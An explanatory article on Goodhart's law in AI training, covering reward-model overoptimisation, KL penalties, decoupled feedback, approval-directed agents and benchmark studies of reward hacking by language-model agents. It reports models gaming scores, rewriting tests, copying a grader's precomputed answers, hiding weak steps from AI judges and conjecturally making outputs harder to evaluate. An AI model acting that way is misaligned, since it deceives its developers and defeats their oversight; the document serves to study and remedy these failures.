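# Goodhart's law in AI training, and delayed or decoupled evaluation as a remedy

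## What Goodhart's law means when a model is trained on a score

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once people start to steer by it. The idea comes from monetary economics. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train many models to raise a score, and that score is nearly always a stand-in for what they want. The *intended goal* is what the developers want from a model, whether or not they can measure it, and the *proxy* is the measurable score that training uses instead. For example, if the intended goal is a helpful answer, the proxy might be a rating from someone who skimmed the answer.

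Training on a proxy often makes a model better by any standard, but it can also produce *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. The obvious remedy is to build a better proxy. Other remedies keep the imperfect proxy and change how the model is evaluated, so that it has fewer ways to exploit the proxy's flaws. Whether such changes can work depends on how proxies fail and how a model's behaviour can affect its own grade.

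### From monetary targets to training scores

Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, made the remark that became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper, on Britain's experience of monetary management, in a 1976 volume. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of a first-person account apparently by Goodhart, the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".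 The same account describes the comment as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version of Goodhart's law most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, citing Keith Hoskin, who had written something close to it in a 1996 book chapter on accountability. McIntyre (2000) gives this history, as do Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit the modern wording to Hoskin alone.

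The 1975 wording is more useful for machine learning because it describes a relationship between two quantities. A developer notices that responses with high scores tend to be good, which is a statistical regularity. The developer then trains a model to produce high scores, which is pressure for control purposes, and the regularity may or may not hold.

### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

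Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. An agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward in total. This total is the *return*, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way:

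return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the current step, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an action loses one unit of reward now and gains ten units three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is more than the one unit lost, so training reinforces the action. With γ = 0.3, the later reward counts as only 0.27, so training discourages the action. With γ = 0, only the current step's reward counts, and the training is *myopic*. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action.

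For a chatbot the simplest arrangement has a single step. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is a score for that response. Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good response, so developers derive the score from human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns from many such comparisons to predict which response a person would pick, and it does this by giving each response a single number. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

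1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so the scale has no natural zero.

The policy then trains against the reward model, which can grade far more responses than people could read. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. But the reward model is still a learned guess at human choices, which are themselves a stand-in for what people want. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that the reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs.

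The *evaluator* is the person, program or model that produces the feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives to human evaluators. AI judges are cheaper than people, but a policy trained on their ratings inherits their blind spots. Automatic checkers, such as test suites for code, are objective but test only something narrow. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess the same mark as a valid proof. The survey's general diagnosis is that every evaluator reduces many different wishes to one number, so behaviours of very different worth get the same score.

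### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is the best-known account of how the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a goal but can see only a metric, and who selects whatever scores above a threshold. In training, the developer is the regulator. The paper distinguishes four variants of the law, which often occur together.

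**Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In training, some responses score well because they are good and others because the reward model happened to err in their favour, and the top of the ranking holds more than its share of the lucky ones. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a goal and an error that are independent and follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy then brings, on average,

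Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

points of the goal. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores four points above average is on average only two points better.

In this simple model, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, though by less than the proxy suggests. Majka and El-Mhamdi call such a case "benign" because the goal continues to improve even as the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the very highest scorers. They also construct a case in which pushing the proxy up drives the expected goal down to its minimum. In that case the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and large errors tend to coincide with low values of the goal. A developer can learn little about which case applies from a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses, because the two cases differ at the extremes.

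**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when optimisation carries the policy outside the range where people observed the proxy tracking the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of human comparisons in which longer answers were always better. A reward model trained on them may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. They report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They also think this variant is mainly responsible for a pattern they measured in their experiments, in which true performance rises and then falls during training. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, since behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

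In **causal** Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does nothing for the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, but length itself contributes nothing. A reward model that learns only the correlation will reward length, and the policy can get that reward by padding its answers. This differs from the extremal case, where the extra words did help up to a point.

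In the **adversarial** form, another agent exploits the metric for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives a simple mathematical model. A statistician fits a scoring formula, such as a credit score, to honest data, and later applicants can falsify their data at a cost. If a variable has weight β in the formula and shifting it by an amount a costs ca²/2, an applicant gains most by shifting it by β/c, and a formula that ignores this overrates the applicant by β²/c. Doubling the weight quadruples the error, so the variables that predicted best in the honest data can become the most misleading.

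In training, for example, an AI judge might read the start and end of a long answer closely and the middle carelessly. A model that learns what the judge overlooks can put its weak steps there. Gao and colleagues left this variant out of their 2022 analysis because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their findings might not hold for models that could. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulation of the judge and concealed errors among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

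The adversarial variant doesn't quite fit training. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that has a different goal from the regulator's and knows how the regulator will select. A policy in training need not have goals or know anything about its evaluator. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward, so a trick that fools the evaluator will become more common whether or not anything in the network represents it as a trick. This mostly makes it easier to choose a remedy, because a change to the training setup can remove the reward for a trick without anyone having to determine what the model intends.

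### A wrong score and a score the agent can alter

The four variants do not distinguish between two problems that need different fixes. For example, an agent that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. The tests work as designed, but they measure the wrong thing. The agent might instead open the file that contains the tests and rewrite them so that any program passes. This second kind of reward hacking, which alters the process that produces the feedback, is called *tampering*.

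Adding more and better tests helps against a program that memorises answers, but does little against an agent with permission to edit the test file, because the agent can edit those tests too. Locking the file prevents the edits, but memorised answers still score as well as before.

Writers do not always distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues list "reward tampering" among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking, but their classification does separate them. It runs from exploiting surface features, such as long-windedness, flattery and polished formatting, to what they call environment-level exploitation, where the agent acts on the tools, logs, tests or cameras used for oversight, for example by rewriting tests. Manheim and Garrabrant have a related category, metric manipulation, with the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without any learning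 and stops them from measuring it.

Gaming a score is harder to distinguish from tampering with the evaluation when the evaluator is human. A response that flatters or misleads a rater changes what the rater believes, but not the rater's instructions or standards. It makes sense to treat this case separately from an agent that rewrites a file, because locking files doesn't prevent it.

### Four couplings between the agent and its evaluation

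An agent can learn from a grade only if the grade depends on its behaviour. But particular links between behaviour and evaluation cause problems, and each remedy removes a different one.

*The graded action can change its own grade.* For example, an agent can rewrite the tests that determine its reward. If the altered tests produce a high reward, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the edit. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since it only needs to make the edit once while trying things at random. *Decoupled feedback* prevents the behaviour being evaluated from influencing its own grade, for instance by asking for ratings of actions that the agent did not carry out.

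An output can change what the evaluator expects to happen. People usually rate a chatbot's advice before anyone has followed it, so they are grading a prediction, and they rely largely on the advice itself to do so. Suppose a model tells a traveller that forty minutes is ample time to change planes at a certain airport. The relieved traveller rates the answer highly and later misses the connection. Nothing interfered with the rating process, but it still rewarded a false reassurance over an unwelcome truth. *Hindsight evaluation* addresses this problem by showing the evaluator the real or simulated consequences before asking for the grade. The evaluator must see those consequences accurately, which isn't guaranteed. Gao and colleagues recall an experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

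The return couples each action to later grades, so an early action can be reinforced because it prepares a better grade. Suppose an agent spends one step obtaining permission to write to the log that its evaluator reads. The step earns no reward, or even a slightly negative one. Three steps later the agent uses the permission and collects a large reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the preparation is worthwhile by the arithmetic given earlier. Inspecting each action's grade separately would not expose the problem, because the preparatory step received an accurate, low grade. Myopic training with *approval* addresses this coupling by reinforcing each action only for its immediate rating, which the evaluator bases partly on the action's expected later consequences.

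Developers use the same score to train the model and to judge it. This coupling limits what they can learn from the score, even if the model has no access to its evaluator. Before training, a high score is evidence of a good response. After long training on that score, a high score could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to exploit the score. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and built a separate reward model from each half. When they trained a policy against one reward model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after roughly 150,000 training samples. Developers who looked only at scores from the reward model used in training would have had no sign of this. A *held-out evaluator* remains usable as a check because its scores are not used to train the policy. It is a better check when its errors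 differ more from those of the evaluator used in training, but two reward models built from the same people's choices will share whatever mistakes those people made.

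## How proxy scores and real performance come apart under training

To measure how a proxy diverges from the intended goal, researchers need to score performance on the goal itself at many points in training. Human raters could do this, but thousands of ratings are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the raters.

### Overoptimisation curves

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true measure of response quality. The paper trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

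They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy alone, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the *KL divergence*:

KL = average of log(new probability / old probability)

The KL divergence is an average over responses from the optimised policy, measured in nats. At 4 nats, a typical response is about e⁴, or 55, times as likely as it was before optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

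With d for the square root of the KL, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, with a gain of α²/(4β) = 1 point. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or picking the best of about 147 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 instead (d = 3) reduces the gain to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, that is d ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8 points, and the gain falls to zero by d ≈ 12. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at either peak.

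One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Single prompts are noisy, though, and the best of 30,000 (a pothole) had a higher gold score than the sponge. The curves describe averages over many prompts. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

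In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Of the two policy sizes compared, the larger gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The paper also calculates that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds, which the paper does not test.

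The experiment's main limitation is that it uses a gold model in place of a person, so it captures errors in learning from labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Early stopping and its price

If true performance rises and then falls, stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but the developer sees only the proxy score. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when a developer can use the proxy alone to stop in time.

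A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy means going as far as possible in the proxy's direction without leaving the solid. The true reward points in another direction, and the angle between them measures how wrong the proxy is.

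In the interior of the feasible region, true reward rises with the proxy as long as the angle between the two reward directions is below 90°. Eventually the optimization path reaches a face of the region and has to follow it, and true reward may fall in the new direction.

Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60° north of east. Each step east gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.5 of true reward. Then the path meets a wall running south-east. Each step south-east along the wall gains 0.71 of proxy but loses 0.26 of true reward.

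Their rule is to stop training once the proxy's gain per step, as a fraction of its largest possible gain, drops below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle between the proxy and the true reward that the developer considers possible. Here sin 60° is 0.87 and the proxy gains only 0.71 per step along the wall, so training stops there. If the wall had run north-east, the proxy would still have gained 0.71 per step while true reward gained 0.97, and the rule would have stopped training anyway. The developer can't tell from the proxy's slowdown which way the wall runs, so a cautious developer has to assume the worse case.

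Their experiments used small artificial environments such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, a figure that depends on how they generated the proxies. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but its caution sacrificed between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle exceeds θ. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, which brings back some of the expense that the proxy was supposed to avoid.

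### KL penalties and extreme errors

The drift penalty used in training chatbots is usually a multiple of the KL divergence. Developers hope the reward model is accurate near the responses it learned from, so they use the penalty to keep the policy close to them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. With or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

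Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely. They model the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and the true value is not, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero, and a true value no better than at the start.

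Very large errors can raise the average score even if they are very rare. Suppose errors larger than t have probability 1/t² under the starting policy. A policy can raise its average score by 10 if it produces errors of 1,000 one time in a hundred, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of under 0.1 nats. It can get the same 10 points from errors of a million, one time in 100,000, with a divergence of under 0.0002 nats. If the probability instead shrinks like e^−t, the divergence is about 10 nats in either case.

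They also proved that when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats to gain 0.026 points of reward. This is decent evidence against the disaster case for those models. It is weaker evidence that the reassuring theorem applies to them, because error and true value probably aren't independent in practice. The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them.

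A KL penalty can also fail without heavy tails. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They capped each component so that no response could earn an extreme reward, and they included a small KL penalty. The proxy score rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90% to 10.9%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit and the answer was supposed to come last, so Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room. A stronger penalty would have kept the model closer to its starting point, but the proxy score would still not have depended on whether the answer was correct.

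### Reward hacking in language model agents

An agent that runs programs and edits files has more ways to raise a score than a chatbot writing one response. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that training itself makes scores diverge from real performance. Çağatan and Zhao turned small grid puzzles into text, each with an observed reward used for training and a hidden reward for what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles.

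Before training, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum on both rewards. After reinforcement learning, they stepped back and forth over a single tile. At the two largest sizes, observed reward reached about 22 and hidden reward ended near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. In this and related puzzles, Çağatan and Zhao tried assigning credit step by step, prompting the models to explore, and rewarding randomness, but none of these removed the problem. The models found the shortcut almost at once and never produced the intended behaviour, so training could not reinforce it.

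Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 finished commercial models on multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis and programming. Each job had an honest solution and some available shortcuts. One job required searching a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, using two calls. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

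DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a hacking rate of only 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further by reinforcement learning alone and V3 mainly on examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning increases hacking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause because everything after the initial training differed.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of reward hacking. Seven agents were asked to build prediction models and improve their scores on a public test. In one task, every data row belonged to some entity, such as a user, and each entity had an arbitrary offset added to its values. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up the offsets. A hidden test revealed this by using new entities, whose offsets the agent couldn't look up. Two AI judges classified 57.1%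 of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

The basic instructions asked for a high public score and did not mention validity, so the agents were arguably doing what they were told. But when Prasad and colleagues added an explicit warning against such shortcuts in half the runs, the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with a drop of 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the warning. In runs that both judges called hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed in their transcripts that they had recognised the problem.

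Hacking may also become more common as a run goes on. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games containing planted exploits and kept their earlier games in memory. Three models often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two others never hacked in this setup.

Averaging these figures into a general rate of reward hacking would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling results from different set-ups, including the 2025 reports by the evaluation group METR of models exploiting visible tests, cached answers and timers. A rate means little without knowing what the agent could access, what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour persisted once someone closed the loophole. Thaman's rules flagged specific events in activity logs, while Prasad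 and colleagues had judges assess the final submission on tasks built around a tempting shortcut. The gap between 14% and 57% may be due more to these differences in method than to differences between the models.

### The finite-evaluation argument

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no realistic evaluator can eliminate reward hacking. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

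The argument starts from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are limited.
- When an agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves as if it divided its effort to maximise a weighted sum of the qualities. The weight on a quality the evaluator covers combines the evaluator's reward with the developers' own valuation, while the weight on an uncovered quality is only a reduced share of the developers' valuation.

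For example, if two qualities are equally valuable but only one is evaluated, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, then splitting one unit of effort evenly gives a total value of 1.41. If the evaluated quality has twice the weight of the other, it gets 80% of the effort, and the total drops by 5%, to 1.34.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into qualities the score doesn't cover, and that the result is worse than the best possible. The strict version of the proof requires every quality to receive some effort. If the ideal split gives no effort to the uncovered quality, the agent may not distort anything. Even where the proof applies, it gives no minimum size for the loss. It also doesn't show that more training makes a model worse, though this happened past the peak in the experiments with a gold model.

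The paper also proves, given the axiom about tools, that coverage shrinks towards zero as tools are added unless evaluation effort grows with the square of their number. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the 55 dimensions and 10% of the 5,050. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the severity of hacking grows without bound, but this relies on distortion always increasing as coverage shrinks, which the earlier proof does not establish. The paper also states that better coverage and better-internalised goals reinforce each other, but offers only an intuition for this.

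Wang and Huang present two more claims as conjectures: that above some level of capability, agents will start spending effort on making their outputs harder to evaluate, and that beyond this threshold a more capable agent may serve its developers worse. They report no experiments on any of these claims.

I think the finiteness of evaluation matters less here than the title suggests.

A finite evaluation would cause no distortion if it were a single score that exactly matched the developers' overall valuation. Distortion comes from leaving out or misweighting things that matter. All real evaluators do this to some degree, so the argument is a good reason to expect some hacking, but not a measure of how much.

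### Patching one flaw at a time

Developers find a flaw in the score, correct it and train again. The standard example is a score that favours excessive length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), adding a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The paper covers methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and their results follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning.

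In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for other behaviors that training might reinforce when long answers are penalized. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, repeating each run four times. Under the strong penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

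Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that undesirable features are correlated, so suppressing one redirects optimisation to another. A length penalty, for instance, discourages hedging. Shorter answers might explain some of the lost accuracy, but they would not explain why the model became more confident as it became less accurate.

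They also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can fail to detect this kind of failure. They constructed four cases that produce identical test results, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. After training, the patch succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces the original bias with another without any improvement in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The cases differ only in the policy that training starts from. Comparing the outputs of policies trained with and without the patch, on both true reward and the other biases, is enough to distinguish them. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reports this full comparison. Many of those corrections may still work, but the published evidence isn't enough to establish that, and even the full comparison covers only the biases someone has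 thought to measure.

Restricting what the agent could reach worked better in Thaman's benchmark. Simple changes to the environment cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, without reducing task success. When Thaman removed the folder of precomputed answers, o3 solved the log problem without a shortcut, even though the scoring hadn't changed. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show which exploits a model would learn during long training in the restricted environment. Restricting access also wouldn't help with the tasks that Prasad and colleagues designed, where the shortcut lies in data the agent needs to read. But a developer can block access without knowing every exploit it would have allowed, whereas correcting the score requires finding each of its flaws.

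## Feedback on actions the agent did not take: the first decoupling proposals

Locking a test file stops an agent from editing it, but only while the lock holds. From 2014 on, several researchers looked for arrangements in which an agent could still interfere with its evaluation but would gain nothing by doing so. In most of them, the agent gets feedback about something other than its current actions. The proposals differ in what they separate and how much useful feedback they give up. Nearly all of this early work is theoretical.

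### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They model such cases with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. This is the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards with one addition, a corruption function C that can differ from state to state:

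observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

C_s returns the true reward in a normal state, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The same formula covers a software bug, a deceived supervisor and an agent that hijacks its own reward signal.

They measure failure by *regret*, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Their first theorem is that if every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

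The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. In one environment, these readings are correct. In the mirror environment, baking is worth 1 and the shower 0, and the corruption function reverses both readings. The robot's experience is the same in both environments, so its behavior must be too. If it spends 100 steps in the shower, it earns 100 in one environment and nothing in the other. If it divides its time equally, it earns 50 in each, which reduces its worst-case regret from 100 to 50, the lowest any policy can guarantee.

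Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function breaks any connection between observed and true reward. But it means that every remedy has to assume something about when feedback is trustworthy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can't avoid the problem just by treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the thing to maximise. They constructed environments in which the agent can move freely, most states have a decent true reward and at most two are corrupt. With 100 potentially corrupt states, the worst-case regret of such an agent approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that looks best, and it can't tell from its observations that this state is corrupt.

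### Reports from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a state exaggerates its own reward, the agent therefore has no other report to check it against. As a remedy, the 2017 paper proposes *decoupled reinforcement learning*, in which an agent in state s sees a reward report for a randomly chosen state, which may be s or another state.

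For example, suppose there are only two states, the kitchen and the shower. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts the reports received there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Three possibilities remain:

- Both readings are right.
- The shower is corrupt, and both true rewards are 0.
- The kitchen is corrupt, and both true rewards are 1.

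Now suppose the agent can get a report on either state from either place, and the reports from both places give the kitchen a value of 0 and the shower a value of 1. If these values were wrong, both places would have to be corrupt, so the reports must be right.

Reports from two places are not always enough to identify a state's true reward. If the agent receives a report in the kitchen that the shower is worth 0, and one in the shower that it is worth 1, it knows that one of the reports is corrupt but not which. A report from a third place would settle it by majority vote. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get reports either from at least one place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

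The agent may need a large number of reports. The proof guarantees learning within an expected 4D × A^(2D) × S³ steps, for S states, A actions and a longest necessary journey of D steps. For a five-by-five grid with four moves, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The proof assumes the agent wanders at random, so a sensible agent would learn much faster, but it would still need reports about every state from a safe place or from several risky ones.

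The more serious limitation is the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and not on which state the report describes. This is much less plausible for a supervisor who misunderstands how showers affect robots than for a faulty sensor, because the supervisor will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hallway and the laboratory. A majority vote would then confirm the mistake. The 2017 result therefore protects against some kinds of tampering and sensor failure, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues also left open the case where the agent's actions can change the corruption function itself, for instance by permanently breaking the channel that carries all reports.

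They applied the condition to several existing ideas. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies it only when there is no corruption. An agent that infers rewards by watching a person act learns mostly about states near the one it is in, so a corrupt state can still mislead it. They were more optimistic about learning values from stories, which an agent can hear in many places, and about careful human evaluations delivered in a laboratory where the designers have secured the channel.

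The experiments did not test any of these proposals for decoupled feedback. They used small grids with one corrupt tile to test ordinary learning algorithms and a different remedy called *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among options with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. With four good tiles available, a standard algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01, while the quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77. These results are a reasonable demonstration of the problem.

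### Rating actions before they happen

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, had already published a related idea in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In the essay, an agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

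This separates Hugh's judgement from the action's later effects on Hugh. Suppose Arthur could delight Hugh by sending him a false report. An agent trying to maximise Hugh's future satisfaction would send it. Arthur would not, as long as Hugh would disapprove beforehand of being deceived. Hugh also has to look ahead, since he should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. Arthur only has to choose the highest-rated next step. A later method called MONA turns this arrangement into a training procedure.

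The main drawback is that Arthur can be less useful than a goal-directed agent. If he finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder, he doesn't play it. Christiano says the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Hugh could partly make up for this by taking hours over each hypothetical rating, using computers and assistants, or judging the many small steps of Arthur's reasoning instead of only the final move. Earlier approval-directed agents could also help him oversee more capable ones. Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that these methods would make such agents as useful as goal-directed ones, but the essay doesn't demonstrate this.

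Hugh's rating scale also needs care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could fix this by making the ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. For example, if needless caution earned 0.995 instead of 0, stopping would have an expected rating of about 0.995 and Arthur would stop. Alternatively, Hugh could rate actions by the information Arthur had at the time. Crossing an unverified bridge would then rate poorly even if the bridge was sound.

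Christiano argued that mistakes should be milder with approval. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do a half-hearted job, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard to achieve it and conceal the problem. This seems right for random carelessness, but it is less convincing if Hugh has consistent blind spots, because Arthur would then choose the actions they favour. Christiano answered that Arthur's internal reasoning could also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur would not look for such errors. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way.

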